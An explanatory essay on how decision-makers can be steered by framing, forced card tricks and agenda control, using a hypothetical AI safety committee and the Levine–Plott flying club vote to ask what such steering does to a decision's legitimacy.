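# Engineered choices: how a decision-maker can be steered by framing or by an outcome fixed in advance, and what that does to the legitimacy of the decision

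## Choices, those who prepare them, and what makes them legitimate

An engineered choice is a decision that one person or body formally makes but someone else has largely settled beforehand. Whoever settles it can do so without authority, threats or lies, often just by wording the question, listing the options, gathering the evidence or setting the order in which things come up. Psychologists have studied part of this as framing, and philosophers and lawyers have studied part of it as manipulation, mostly in medicine, advertising and politics.

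In a hypothetical case, an AI company announces that its new model will go on sale on the 14th of the month. On the 9th, its safety committee receives a twelve-page summary of the test results and a form with two boxes, "approve" and "approve with extra monitoring". The company's rules allow the committee to refuse, but the form has no box for that, and the sales team has already taken orders. The committee approves with extra monitoring.

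The committee is the chooser, the person or body with formal authority to decide. The staff who wrote the summary and drew up the form are the preparer, meaning whoever words the question, lists the options, gathers the evidence or sets the order before the chooser decides. A preparer can be one clerk or a dozen people who never meet. Whoever announced the date also did some of the preparing, perhaps without thinking about the committee. There is nothing wrong with having a preparer, since a committee that wrote all its own briefings would get very little done. But an outsider who sees only the signed form can't tell whose decision it was.

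A preparer can steer the pick by making the chooser more likely to choose a target option, which students of card tricks call a decision force. A preparer can also leave the pick free but make it irrelevant, so that the same result follows whatever the chooser picks. They call this an outcome force. The two-box form is an example of steering. If the company would have shipped on the 14th even after a refusal, the committee's pick was irrelevant.

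### How much the wording can do

Framing means presenting the same facts or options in one way rather than another. In the standard demonstration, reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman gave a short classroom questionnaire to students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia. They asked the students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 students read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme, the sure option. Another 155 students read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, while under the second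 there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the sure option.

Saving 200 of 600 people is the same outcome as losing 400 of them, and the gamble saves 200 people on average in both versions. Preferring certainty or a gamble is a matter of taste, but a preference that flips with the wording is much harder to defend. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of these students (72% minus 22%) would have taken the sure option under one wording and turned it down under the other, so whoever worded the question determined their choice.

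Tversky and Kahneman explain this by proposing that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The word "saved" sets that point at everyone dead, and the word "die" sets it at everyone alive. The value a person puts on a gain or loss, *v*, flattens as the numbers grow in either direction. Saving 200 people is therefore worth more than a third of what saving 600 is worth, *v*(200) > ⅓*v*(600), so people prefer the sure option. Likewise, 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, *v*(−400) < ⅔*v*(−600), so when the options are described as deaths, they prefer the gamble. (The full theory also replaces the probabilities with "decision weights", which I omit because they do not change the basic idea.)

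People may also choose differently when two decisions are combined into one. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions at once. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen together by 73% of people. Combined, they give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is better whatever happens. When 86 other people saw the two pairs already added up, all of them chose the better pair. A preparer who puts two questions to a committee separately might therefore get a combination that no member would accept if the options were added up.

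The framing effect in the disease problem has been replicated, at about half its original size. In *Investigating variation in replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with 6,271 people in 36 samples. The difference between the wordings was 0.60 standard deviations (99% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.67), compared with 1.13 in the original. The effect was statistically significant in 86% of the samples and hardly varied between American and foreign participants, or between laboratory and web.

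At least one study clearly failed to find a framing effect. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, put a version about loosening COVID restrictions to 1,000 Americans in the autumn of 2020 and found a gap of about 5 percentage points between the two wordings, too small to tell from chance. The rest of his evidence suggests that framing can still affect people when the stakes feel real. He collected eleven other estimates from that year, and most were at least as large as the one from Klein and colleagues. In his own sample, the gap was about 20 points among respondents who knew somebody who had died of COVID, although there were too few of them to be sure of it.

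Framing effects may also depend on what the options leave out. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and some readers take it to mean *at least* 200. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (DeKay and Dou, 2024) showed that the effect can grow, vanish or reverse depending on whether each description covers the good part of an outcome, the bad part or both. Most earlier studies had found no effect when both options were fully described, which would have given committees an easy remedy. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) tested that remedy on a larger scale, with 1,697 American adults, 477 of whom saw complete descriptions. Mismatched descriptions accounted for part of the effect, but some of it remained even when the descriptions were complete. Stating both the good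 and bad parts of every option is still worth doing, but it doesn't make the wording neutral.

Expertise gives little protection against framing. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. According to Gaines, Kahneman later wrote that Tversky had also found it among public-health officials, including people who make decisions about vaccines. But the choices in the disease experiments were hypothetical, and people made them after reading a few lines of text. It is an open question how much the wording would sway a committee that debates for an afternoon.

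### When influence becomes manipulation

A surgeon describing an operation's risks must quote a 90% survival rate, a 10% fatality rate, or both in some order. Some defenders of nudges (subtle, non-coercive influences meant to get people to choose better) conclude that deliberate framing can't be manipulative, since some framing is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives a good reply. Passengers on a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse a man who uses the crush to bump a rival for a job out of the door as it closes. Deliberate framing therefore needs its own defence, and whether it has one depends on what manipulation is, which philosophers have not agreed on.

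One view is that manipulation is hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, describe online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by exploiting their vulnerabilities. They count an influence as hidden if its target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. This view fits the disease problem well, because a person who reads one wording has no reason to imagine the other. It has trouble explaining nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which people commonly call manipulative but which are almost impossible to miss. Other theorists have suggested that the manipulator's *intention* is hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone isn't hiding that either.

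Robert Noggle's 1996 account defines manipulation by the state of mind the manipulator tries to produce. On this account, beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should fit the situation. To manipulate someone is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of such standards. Iago is the model case because he gives Othello false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and unjustified jealousy. Nagging is hard to fit into this account too, since a parent who gives in may believe nothing false and feel nothing out of place. Noggle widened the account in 2025 to cover nagging. He now describes manipulation as influence that works by inducing mistakes, and a parent who gives in against their own better judgement has made a mistake. Whether pressure works that way is still in dispute, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

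Michael Klenk focuses instead on the manipulator's attitude. In *(Online) manipulation: sometimes hidden, always careless* (2021), he argues that a manipulator picks a method of influence without regard to whether it shows the other person any reasons to do what the manipulator wants. For example, a web designer might try forty versions of a consent button and keep whichever gets the most clicks. The designer may have no wish to mislead anyone and no idea why that version gets more clicks. The problem with this account is that it also covers harmless carelessness. Someone who wears a good suit to a job interview is probably not asking whether the suit gives the interviewer a reason to hire them, and it would be odd to call that manipulation.

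The accounts treat the safety committee's form differently. Its members can see that there are two boxes, so the influence is hidden only if they fail to notice what is missing. On Noggle's account, it matters whether someone wanted them to believe that they could not refuse. On Klenk's, it could be enough that a busy employee reused the form from the last launch because it had got a quick answer. This last possibility seems the most realistic for institutions, and a definition that requires an intent to mislead would exclude it.

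A workable definition of manipulation in such cases is influence that bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning. An honest preparer would instead give reasons that survive scrutiny. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, uses a similar definition but also requires the manipulator to act deliberately.

It leaves plenty of room for rational persuasion. An engineer who thinks the model is safe can say so as forcefully as she likes, provided she hands over the test data and her case still stands after the committee has checked it. Coercion changes the options themselves. A director who threatens to sack anyone who votes no leaves the members' reasoning intact but attaches a heavy penalty to one of the answers. Deception means deliberately causing false beliefs, for example with a forged test result, and Akbulut and colleagues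 class it as a special case of manipulation. The wider category matters because a preparer can also manipulate with true statements, as in the disease problem, where both wordings are accurate.

None of this quite covers a choice that makes no difference. If the company will ship whatever the committee decides, the committee may still weigh the evidence well, under no threat and with every option on the form. Its members' only mistake is believing that their answer matters.

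### Being legitimate and seeming so

Now suppose somebody manoeuvred the committee into approving a model that really is safe. The result is fine, but the decision still lacks legitimacy, the quality that gives other people reason to accept a decision as properly made.

Whether a decision is legitimate is a separate question from whether people believe it is. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) make this distinction for automated decision systems, which is software that wholly or partly makes decisions about people, for example in university admissions or pre-trial detention. Normative legitimacy depends on whether those in control meet the conditions that make their power permissible, while descriptive legitimacy depends on whether the public *believes* they do. Stone and Mittelstadt criticize much of the writing on technology for studying the belief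 and leaving the conditions unexamined. The public can wrongly believe a company is upstanding, as it did with Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron until their misconduct came out.

They expect the gap to be especially wide for automated systems, because people stop re-examining what they use every day, computed results look objective, and many of the systems are proprietary, so outsiders can't inspect them. They treat public belief as a rough guide at best, but they don't dismiss it, since losing it can force an institution to change. They also distinguish legitimacy from accuracy, expertise and efficiency, so the model's safety does not make the committee's decision legitimate.

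Engineering a choice exploits the same gap. The committee's signature reassures customers and regulators because they assume the committee could have withheld it, but the signature looks the same if the committee couldn't. The members may be just as reassured, so asking them whether they felt free to decide would settle very little. It would be more useful to find out what would have happened if they had refused.

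Stone and Mittelstadt also argue that outside experts who build a decision system end up making substantive policy choices, though they never went through whatever process entitled the original institution to make them. The same is true of the employee who drew up the two-box form. Under the company's rules, the committee could refuse, and nobody had the power to remove that option.

The committee's vote is an AI oversight decision, which is a decision to permit, restrict, release, stop or regulate an AI system, or to approve what it does. A parliament makes one when it passes a law on AI, and so does a claims handler who clicks "approve" on a payment that a program has recommended. A bank employee who accepts a credit score that a program computed also makes one, if the employee has the authority to reject the score, but the score itself is not an oversight decision. People can change roles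 from one decision to the next. When the safety committee reports its approval to a regulator, it becomes the preparer, and the regulator will read its summary.

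## Card tricks in which the chosen card is fixed in advance

The members of the safety committee might sincerely say that they had felt free to decide. Some of the best evidence on how much weight such a statement deserves comes from card tricks. A magician can determine which card a spectator gets, and a researcher can then ask the spectator how free the choice felt.

Magicians call these techniques forces. In *Mind control trick*, the psychologists Pailhès and Kuhn give two conditions for a successful force. It must affect either the spectator's decision (a decision force) or the outcome of that decision (an outcome force), and the spectator must feel free in choosing and in control of the result. The requirement that the spectator feel free excludes open persuasion. In *A Psychologically Based Taxonomy of Magicians' Forcing Techniques*, Pailhès, Rensink and Kuhn don't count a sales pitch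 as a force, because the customer knows what the salesman wants.

### Steering the pick

In the position force, the magician lays four cards face down in a row and asks the spectator to push one forward. Most people use their right hand and choose the card that is easiest to reach, which is the third from their left. Kuhn, Pailhès and Lan, in *Forcing you to experience wonder*, tried this on 60 people at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and 60% chose the third card, compared with the 25% expected by chance. People who used their left hand tended to choose the card in front of that hand, so convenience seems to explain the effect.

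The experimenter also asked everybody how free the choice had felt, from 1 (not free at all) to 10 (very free). Among people who used their right hand, those who took the target card gave an average rating of 9.0 and the others gave 8.6, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Those who took the target card guessed that 38% of people would do the same, but 66% of right-hand choosers did.

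These people were partly right to feel free, because nothing stopped them from taking another card and they got the card they pushed. They were wrong only about how predictable they had been. The effect may be much weaker when people care which option they get, since the backs of four playing cards give nobody a reason to prefer one.

Drawing attention to the decision seems to weaken the force. In two later experiments with 100 people each, the experimenter asked some participants just to push a card forward and others to choose a card and then push it. Pailhès and Kuhn report that the share taking the easiest card dropped from 60% to 35% when people were asked to choose. This reminder would be a simple safeguard, but it may not be reliable. The instruction in the Tsinghua experiment also told people to choose a card and push it forward, and 60% still took the third card.

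Steering somebody to one card out of 52 is harder. The British mentalist Derren Brown devised a routine for this, known as mental priming, in which the performer claims to transmit a card by thought. The performer makes a diamond shape with both hands while asking the spectator to imagine a screen, then quickly draws small 3s in the air. Pailhès and Kuhn tested the routine in *Influencing choices with conversational primes* (2020), and 18% of participants picked the three of diamonds, compared with less than 2% expected by chance. Nearly 40% picked a three of any suit, compared with about 8% expected by chance.

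Cole and Millett (2023), in *Visual Cognition and the Science of Magic*, think this result was a false positive. They tested another prime attributed to Brown. The syllable "king", hidden in a word like "thinking", is supposed to make people think of a king. In the larger of their two experiments, with 600 people, 21% of those who read the hidden syllable chose a king, and so did 19% of those who didn't. This is good evidence against the "king" prime. But a syllable buried in a word is a much fainter hint than a finger drawing a 3 in the air, so this evidence doesn't tell us much about the three of diamonds. A direct replication of the original routine would be more informative.

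The visual riffle force can succeed far more often. The magician asks the spectator to pick a card by eye, then flips through the deck, showing the target slightly longer than the rest. Pailhès and Kuhn give success rates between 30% and 98%, depending on whether people saw a live performance or a computer version. But a magician can also riffle the deck so that the target is the only card anyone can properly see. Pailhès and colleagues class this as a restriction, and it is closer to the safety committee's two-box form than to mind control.

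The psychologist Geoff Cole made a more general objection in 2020. According to Pailhès and colleagues, he pointed out that many forces leave the spectator's decision completely free, which makes them a doubtful way to study psychological influence. In his title, he says there is "little psychological influence" in forcing. For decision forces, the evidence mostly supports him. Magicians use them only when they can cover a failure. In the live routine that Shalom and colleagues studied in *Choosing in Freedom or Forced to Choose?* (2013), the magician produced the chosen card by sleight of hand whenever the force failed, and no spectator caught him.

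Pailhès and colleagues largely agree in their reply. They say that most forces change the impact of the decision rather than the decision itself, and they made this distinction the main division of their taxonomy. I think the reply succeeds, because a magician who has already fixed the result doesn't need to influence the spectator's pick. But it means that experiments with outcome forces can't show that people are easy to steer, only that they are bad at noticing when their choice has no effect.

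### Leaving the pick free

The criss-cross force goes like this:

1. Before the trick starts, the magician puts the target card on top of the deck.
2. The spectator cuts the deck anywhere and puts the top part on the table, next to the bottom part.
3. The magician lays the bottom part crosswise over the top part.
4. After a little small talk, the magician lifts off the upper pile, points to the lower one and tells the spectator to take "their" card.

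The lower pile is the original top of the deck, so the spectator gets the target card wherever they cut.

For *The apparent action causation* (2020), Pailhès and Kuhn performed the trick for 60 people in a university café. With half of them, the experimenter put the other pile on top, so that these people really did get the card they had cut to. Everybody then rated, from 0 to 100, how free they had felt to cut where they wanted and how much control they had over the card they ended up with. Only 2 of the 30 people in the forced group realized that their cut had made no difference. The average rating for control was 47, and the two groups hardly differed. (With so few people, the data can't rule out a difference of up to about half a standard deviation either way.)

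People were no better at spotting the trick when the experimenter didn't distract them during the pause before they took the card, or left out the pause as well. Only 4 of 90 people spotted it across all the versions. Pailhès and Kuhn surveyed 91 magicians, who thought that the pause and the distraction were the most important factors in making the trick work.

Pailhès and Kuhn then made the trick easier to detect by numbering the backs of the cards, so that anyone could see the original top card coming back. Only 5 of 30 people noticed. With another 30 people, the experimenter skipped the cross and just pointed to the original top card after the cut, and 14 noticed. Those who missed it typically explained that they had expected to get the card they cut to, so they hadn't paid attention to the numbers. Pailhès and Kuhn suggest that people replace an unfamiliar procedure with the familiar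 one it resembles. A committee member who is used to votes that decide the outcome could make the same mistake when the outcome is already fixed.

The equivoque, or magician's choice, relies on an ambiguous instruction. The magician lays out four cards, one of which is the target, and asks the spectator to touch two. If the target is among them, the magician keeps those two and removes the others. Otherwise, the magician removes the two that the spectator touched. The spectator then touches one of the remaining two cards, and the magician keeps or removes it by the same rule, so the target is always left. Touching a card can mean choosing it or rejecting it, and the magician decides which after seeing what the spectator touched. A company could treat its safety committee in the same way. If the committee asked for more tests, the company could treat the request as a reason to delay the launch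 or as work to do afterwards, depending on the launch date it already had in mind.

Pailhès, Kumari and Kuhn, in *The Magician's Choice*, performed the equivoque with 101 people and excluded four because the experimenter made mistakes. The rest rated their freedom to touch the cards they wanted at 80 out of 100 and the impact of their choices on the final card at 53. None of them worked out the trick. For 46% of them, the experimenter had kept what they touched in one round and discarded it in the other, but this inconsistency did not lower their ratings of their impact. In a second experiment, 50 people went through the trick three times and always ended up with the card in the same position. Again, nobody worked out the trick, but they felt less free each time.

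The third experiment used slips of paper naming four holiday destinations, and the forced one was always Paris. Of the 84 participants, 40 went through the equivoque. The experimenter told the other 44 at the start that they were going to have Paris, then asked them to touch the slips anyway. People in the equivoque group rated their impact on the destination at 62, and those in the other group rated theirs at 44. That second rating is oddly high for people who had been told the outcome, partly because 11 of them forgot what the experimenter had said. These 11 agreed slightly more strongly than the equivoque group that they had chosen the destination (64 compared with 59).

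This experiment also gives weak evidence that people are less easily fooled when they care about the options. In the equivoque group, people agreed much more strongly that they had chosen the destination when the experimenter had treated their touches consistently (75) than inconsistently (45). Some of those treated consistently probably wanted Paris and touched it both times, so it's hard to say how much of the gap comes from the others noticing the inconsistency.

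### Defending a choice one did not make

People may even give reasons for a choice they didn't make. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose between photographs of two faces, secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the rejected one, and asked them to explain their choice. According to Pailhès and Kuhn, most participants didn't notice the swap and gave elaborate justifications based on the face they had turned down. This is called choice blindness.

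Later experiments found the same effect in consumer choices and political attitudes. Hall and colleagues (2013) covertly altered people's answers to a political survey and got them to accept and endorse the altered score. Much of this work comes from the same research group, but Rieznik and colleagues (2017), in a large experiment on political decisions, also found that people often missed such switches. These results are more worrying than the card tricks, since voters presumably care more about their politics than about which card they pick.

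Studies agree less about whether people come to like an option more after being misled into thinking they chose it. Johansson and colleagues (2014) found that people who had received the wrong face later rated it as more attractive and tended to choose it when they saw the same pair again. Pailhès and colleagues looked for a similar effect with Paris and didn't find one. People who went through the equivoque rated Paris at 68, and people who were simply told they were getting it rated it at 72. The results may differ because Johansson and colleagues asked people to justify their supposed choice before rating it, while Pailhès and colleagues did not. If so, a committee that has to write up its reasons for a decision somebody else fixed might end up more attached to it than a committee that only signs a form, though this is speculation that goes beyond these experiments.

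People can also make the opposite error. Vogel, Hall and colleagues found in *The right face at the wrong place* (2024) that people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted when they reached it through the wrong action. They seem to have relied on whether their movement had gone as intended.

### How much the feeling is worth

A rating of around 50 out of 100 is hardly a confident claim to have been in control. People in the equivoque experiments often explained their ratings by saying they had only four cards to choose from, which has nothing to do with the trick. The comparison in the first criss-cross experiment is better evidence, because people who really had cut to their card claimed about as much control as people who got the magician's card.

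People did feel more in control in the position force, where the spectator's push really does determine the card. They rated their control at 82, well above the ratings for either outcome force. Pailhès and colleagues suggest that the feeling may also depend on whether the magician handles the cards after the spectator has chosen. When Pailhès and Kuhn numbered the cards, participants who saw through the trick reported less control than those who didn't. People's sense of control therefore seems to depend on what they believe about the procedure, and they can feel in control even when that belief is false.

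Feeling free is therefore poor evidence of having decided the outcome, and survey responses saying that a procedure felt fair have a similar weakness. Most of these experiments lasted a few minutes at a café table, with nothing at stake. If someone thinks to check, a committee with weeks to work and access to the company's rules is much more likely to discover that its vote has no effect.

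## A flying club vote steered by its agenda

When a group makes a decision, the person who prepares the choice can also steer it through the agenda, which is the order and grouping in which the group considers or votes on the alternatives. The agenda can determine which alternative wins even if every member understands every question and votes honestly.

Michael Levine and Charles Plott, who worked at Caltech and at the University of Southern California's law school, belonged to a flying club of about 65 members that was about to choose a new fleet of aircraft. They had a chance to write the agenda and designed it to get the planes they wanted. *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions* (Levine and Plott, 1975) describes what happened and presents a theory and some experiments. Levine and Plott later turned this work into two articles, *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977)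 for lawyers and *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) for economists.

### The meeting

Earlier discussions had cut the number of possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred. Members held strong and conflicting opinions about the rest, and planned to settle the matter by majority vote at a single meeting.

Nobody can vote on a few hundred fleets in an evening, so the agenda broke the decision into questions about parts of the fleet:

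- On the total number of planes, the club voted 14 to 6 for seven.
- On the number of secondary planes, which would supplement the main type, 13 members voted for two.
- On the type of plane, the vote was a 10 to 10 tie.

Each answer eliminated every fleet that didn't fit it. Once the club had settled on seven planes, members could no longer choose a six-plane fleet, even if they would have preferred it to the seven-plane fleet the club ended up with. The tie had a similar effect, because majority rule gives no answer when a vote splits evenly, and the result then depends on the group's tie-breaking rule.

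The first two votes are weak evidence of support for the combination, even though each looks like a solid majority. In two of the three votes, the counts add up to 20. If the same 20 people voted each time, as few as seven of them may have voted for both seven planes and two secondary planes (14 + 13 − 20 = 7). The other 13 would each have lost at least one of the two votes. Twenty people is also less than a third of the club.

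The agenda called for a written ballot on one question and a show of hands on another. The voting method can matter as much as the order of the questions. During a show of hands, members can see where the majority lies and use that information in the next vote. With a written ballot, they learn only the total, and only after somebody has counted the votes. Whoever prepares the agenda might want everyone to see a vote they expect to win comfortably, and might want to keep a closer one private.

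The agenda also limited the choices of the chairman, the obvious person to suspect of steering the meeting. He tried to change the agenda and failed.

After the meeting, Levine and Plott reconstructed the members' preferences over whole fleets. They found that one fleet, which the club had not chosen, would have beaten each of the others in a one-to-one vote. Such an alternative is called a Condorcet winner.

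This is the most important finding from the meeting, and it depends on what members said they preferred after the decision was over. People's memories of their own preferences can shift, as the choice blindness experiments suggest. But if members had come to like the fleet they had just bought, their reports would have favored it, and it still lost to another fleet in the reconstruction. A bigger problem is that this was a single meeting with no control, so nobody can be sure what the club would have chosen under a different agenda. Levine and Plott had also written the agenda they were studying, and they had an interest in showing that it had worked.

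### How the most popular fleet can lose

A fleet that would beat every other fleet in a head-to-head vote can still lose a series of majority votes, as a made-up example shows. A club with five members can buy six planes, seven identical planes, or seven planes of mixed types.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Six | Seven identical | Seven mixed |
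| Bob | Six | Seven mixed | Seven identical |
| Cara | Seven identical | Six | Seven mixed |
| Dan | Seven mixed | Six | Seven identical |
| Eve | Seven mixed | Seven identical | Six |

Six planes is the Condorcet winner. It beats seven identical planes 3 to 2, with the votes of Ann, Bob and Dan, and seven mixed planes 3 to 2, with the votes of Ann, Bob and Cara.

Now suppose that the first vote on the agenda is how many planes to buy, and members vote for the number in their favourite fleet. Cara, Dan and Eve vote for seven, so seven wins by 3 to 2. The club then chooses between identical and mixed planes, and Bob, Dan and Eve vote for mixed. The club buys seven mixed planes, although three of its five members would have preferred six.

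The problem is that "seven" covers two fleets with different supporters. Cara and Dan both vote for seven, but each hopes for a fleet that the other would reject in favour of six. If the club had first asked which seven-plane fleet was better, and then put the winner against six planes, six would have won. Every member has the same preferences under both agendas, and every question is fair on its own.

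An agenda can steer a vote without changing how anyone sees the options, whereas rewording a single question, as in the disease problem, works by changing how people see an option. Cara can describe all three fleets accurately and rank them sensibly, and the procedure will still give her the one she likes least. This makes agenda control hard to fit into accounts that explain manipulation by a mistake in the target's thinking. If Cara made a mistake, it was about what her vote for seven would lead to.

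### When the order is everything

In the five-member example, the club could have found the Condorcet winner by always voting on two whole fleets at a time. If members vote sincerely, meaning for whichever of the two they prefer, the Condorcet winner wins every vote it enters, so the order of the votes doesn't affect the result. But some groups have no Condorcet winner, and then the order can decide the result.

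Suppose three members are choosing a colour for the planes. From best to worst, Ann ranks the colours red, white, blue. Bob ranks them white, blue, red, and Cara ranks them blue, red, white. Red beats white by 2 to 1, white beats blue by 2 to 1, and blue beats red by 2 to 1. Each member's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a voting cycle.

The agenda puts two colours to a vote and then puts the winner against the third:

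1. If red faces white first, red wins and then loses to blue.
2. If white faces blue first, white wins and then loses to red.
3. If blue faces red first, blue wins and then loses to white.

Whichever colour comes last wins. Someone who writes the agenda and wants blue planes only has to hold blue back until the end.

The members can partly defend themselves by looking ahead. Suppose blue is held back for the second vote. Ann can foresee that if red wins the first vote, it will lose to blue, her least favourite. She should therefore vote for white even though she prefers red, which is called strategic voting. White then beats red in the first vote and blue in the second.

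The preparer can still pick the winner when members vote strategically, but now needs to know how they think. A preparer who wants blue should hold back *red*, so that the first vote is between white and blue. Bob knows that white would go on to lose to red, his least favourite, so he votes for blue along with Cara. Blue wins and then beats red.

### Testing the agenda in the laboratory

The club's vote could have come out as it did by chance. To test this, Plott and Levine offered 21 people five alternatives, with payoffs that gave different people reason to want different results. They then ran four agendas with the same payoffs, so any difference in the outcomes would have to come from the agenda or from chance.

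Three of the four agendas produced the intended result. In the fourth case, a straw vote (an informal, non-binding vote) revealed that everybody ranked one of the options last. This exception helps explain why an agenda works. A member choosing between two groups of options must guess which option would win in each group. If one group contains a terrible option, a cautious member may vote against the whole group. Once members know that nobody wants the terrible option, they no longer have that reason to reject its group.

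Three results out of four is not much data. Plott and Levine concluded only that the club's decision "cannot be dismissed as accidental", and they accepted that their principles needed improvement. They also said it was still unknown how far an agenda can control a group.

The early experiments severely restricted conversation, whereas members of a real club talk to each other, and several theories predicted that talking would weaken the agenda's influence. Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978) tested this in *Communication and Agenda Influence* with a set-up designed to encourage group discussion, and the agenda remained the main factor in what the group chose. This makes the flying club result more believable, although two of the three researchers had also run the original experiments. It also suggests that long, open debate doesn't protect a committee from the agenda's influence if members discuss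 one agenda item at a time.

Experience may offer better protection. Eckel and Holt (1989), in *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments*, had committees vote through a fixed series of two-way choices. At first, people voted without looking ahead. Strategic voting became more common with experience, especially when people kept the same preferences from one meeting to the next. This repetition increased strategic voting more than publicly announcing how many voters had each set of preferences. The flying club met only once to choose its fleet, so its members had no such practice. A committee that makes the same kind of decision every month has a better chance of noticing how its agenda affects the outcome.

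But clever voters are not a reliable defense against an agenda setter. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) disputes the view that strategic voting greatly reduces an agenda setter's power. That view assumed one special type of agenda, called an amendment agenda. Real committees and legislatures, including the US Congress, often use other types. When the theory includes all the types common in parliamentary practice, the agenda has more influence, even if everybody votes strategically.

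The other reason comes from *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023), which models an agenda setter who proposes one policy after another, fitting each to whatever the previous votes have left in place. The voters are sophisticated and the agenda setter can't make binding promises about later proposals, but she still gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, wherever the process starts. The result depends on a condition about preferences, which holds when there are many possible policies, for example when a group is dividing up money. This is a mathematical result about idealized voters, and the model gives the agenda setter more freedom than Levine and Plott had with a list of questions for one meeting. But it shows that voters' sophistication isn't enough to stop an agenda setter from controlling the outcome.

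### Steering a group by splitting it up

Four decades after Plott's work on the flying club vote, Plott and Merlob (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, studied an administrator who wants a group of ten people to choose a particular option out of fifteen. The administrator can't remove options, bribe anybody or dictate the choice, and knows only part of what the members want, which the administrator might learn through interviews and private conversations.

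The administrator can organize the group, however. The design has three steps:

1. The administrator sets up two subcommittees and assigns the members, the chairpersons and a share of the options to each.
2. Each subcommittee chooses one of its options by majority vote. If it fails to agree on a change, it gets a default option that the administrator has picked.
3. All ten members vote between the two options that the subcommittees have chosen.

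An administrator could, for example, send the target to a subcommittee where it has a majority and make sure that the other subcommittee proposes something even less popular. The final vote is then a real majority vote, but the target faces an opponent it can beat. Plott and Merlob describe this as a divide-and-conquer strategy. It works only if the subcommittees stay separate, since members who could talk and form alliances across the whole group might foresee the result.

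In their experiments, the group tended to choose the target, and the participants thought the process was fair. The card tricks showed the same thing on a smaller scale. The participants didn't know what the administrator wanted or what the subcommittees were for. Plott and Merlob write that a group might strongly reject such a mechanism if it were consulted about the design's aims and consequences. They also suggest that keeping people uninformed may be a key to its success.

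### Whether anything was subverted

Levine and Plott defended what they did by arguing that a group may have no preference independent of the procedure it uses. If so, an agenda can't subvert the group's preference. Social choice theory gives this some support. *Agenda Influence and its Implications* draws on research suggesting that there is probably no non-dictatorial way to combine people's preferences into reliably consistent and rational group choices.

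The defence is convincing for the three members choosing a colour, because they have no majority preference among red, white and blue until somebody picks a voting order. If the preparer picks the order that leads to blue, a member who wanted red can complain about the preparer's motives, but can't truthfully say that the majority wanted red, because a majority preferred blue to red.

This argument is much less convincing for the flying club. By Levine and Plott's own reconstruction, one fleet would have beaten each of the others head-to-head, so the members did have a majority preference that didn't depend on the order of the votes. Levine and Plott could reply that head-to-head majorities aren't the only measure of what a group wants, because they count weak and strong preferences equally, and the fleet that won the actual vote may have had fewer but keener supporters. That is possible,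 but they would need evidence of how strongly the members felt, and their own preference for that fleet isn't evidence that the club wanted it.

How widely the defence applies depends on how often groups have no Condorcet winner. In public elections, this is rare. *BallotRank* (2026) found a Condorcet winner in all but two of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States, and in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections. One of the few exceptions was the 2022 election for an Oakland school director, in which no candidate beat all the others head-to-head. Hutchinson won under the ranked-choice rules, but *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) argues that head-to-head comparisons also give a case for another candidate, Manigo.

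Condorcet winners may be less common in smaller groups. *BallotRank* also covers 22,309 polls from a free online voting service, and only 73.62% of these had one. Some of the rest may have been ties, which are common when few people vote, so 26% probably overestimates how often cycles occur. The polls also vary widely in their numbers of voters and options. Still, a flying club with 20 voters and hundreds of possible fleets resembles some of these polls more than it resembles a council election.

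Some people dismiss the problem of cycles and agenda control because cycles are rare. Mackie (2003), in *Democracy Defended*, argues that neither is harmful, frequent or irremediable enough to worry about when judging democracy. Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Parliamentary Voting Procedures*, partly support him. They studied two common procedures, one in which a parliament compares alternatives in pairs and one in which it accepts or rejects them one at a time. Using real preference data, they found that controlling the result through the agenda was typically impossible.

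This is good news for parliaments that vote in those ways on a known list of alternatives. It is less reassuring for the flying club, because Levine and Plott also decided which features of a fleet to turn into questions, and that was how a Condorcet winner could lose. The rarity of cycles also undermines their defence, because if most groups have a Condorcet winner, then most groups have a majority preference that whoever prepares the agenda can subvert.

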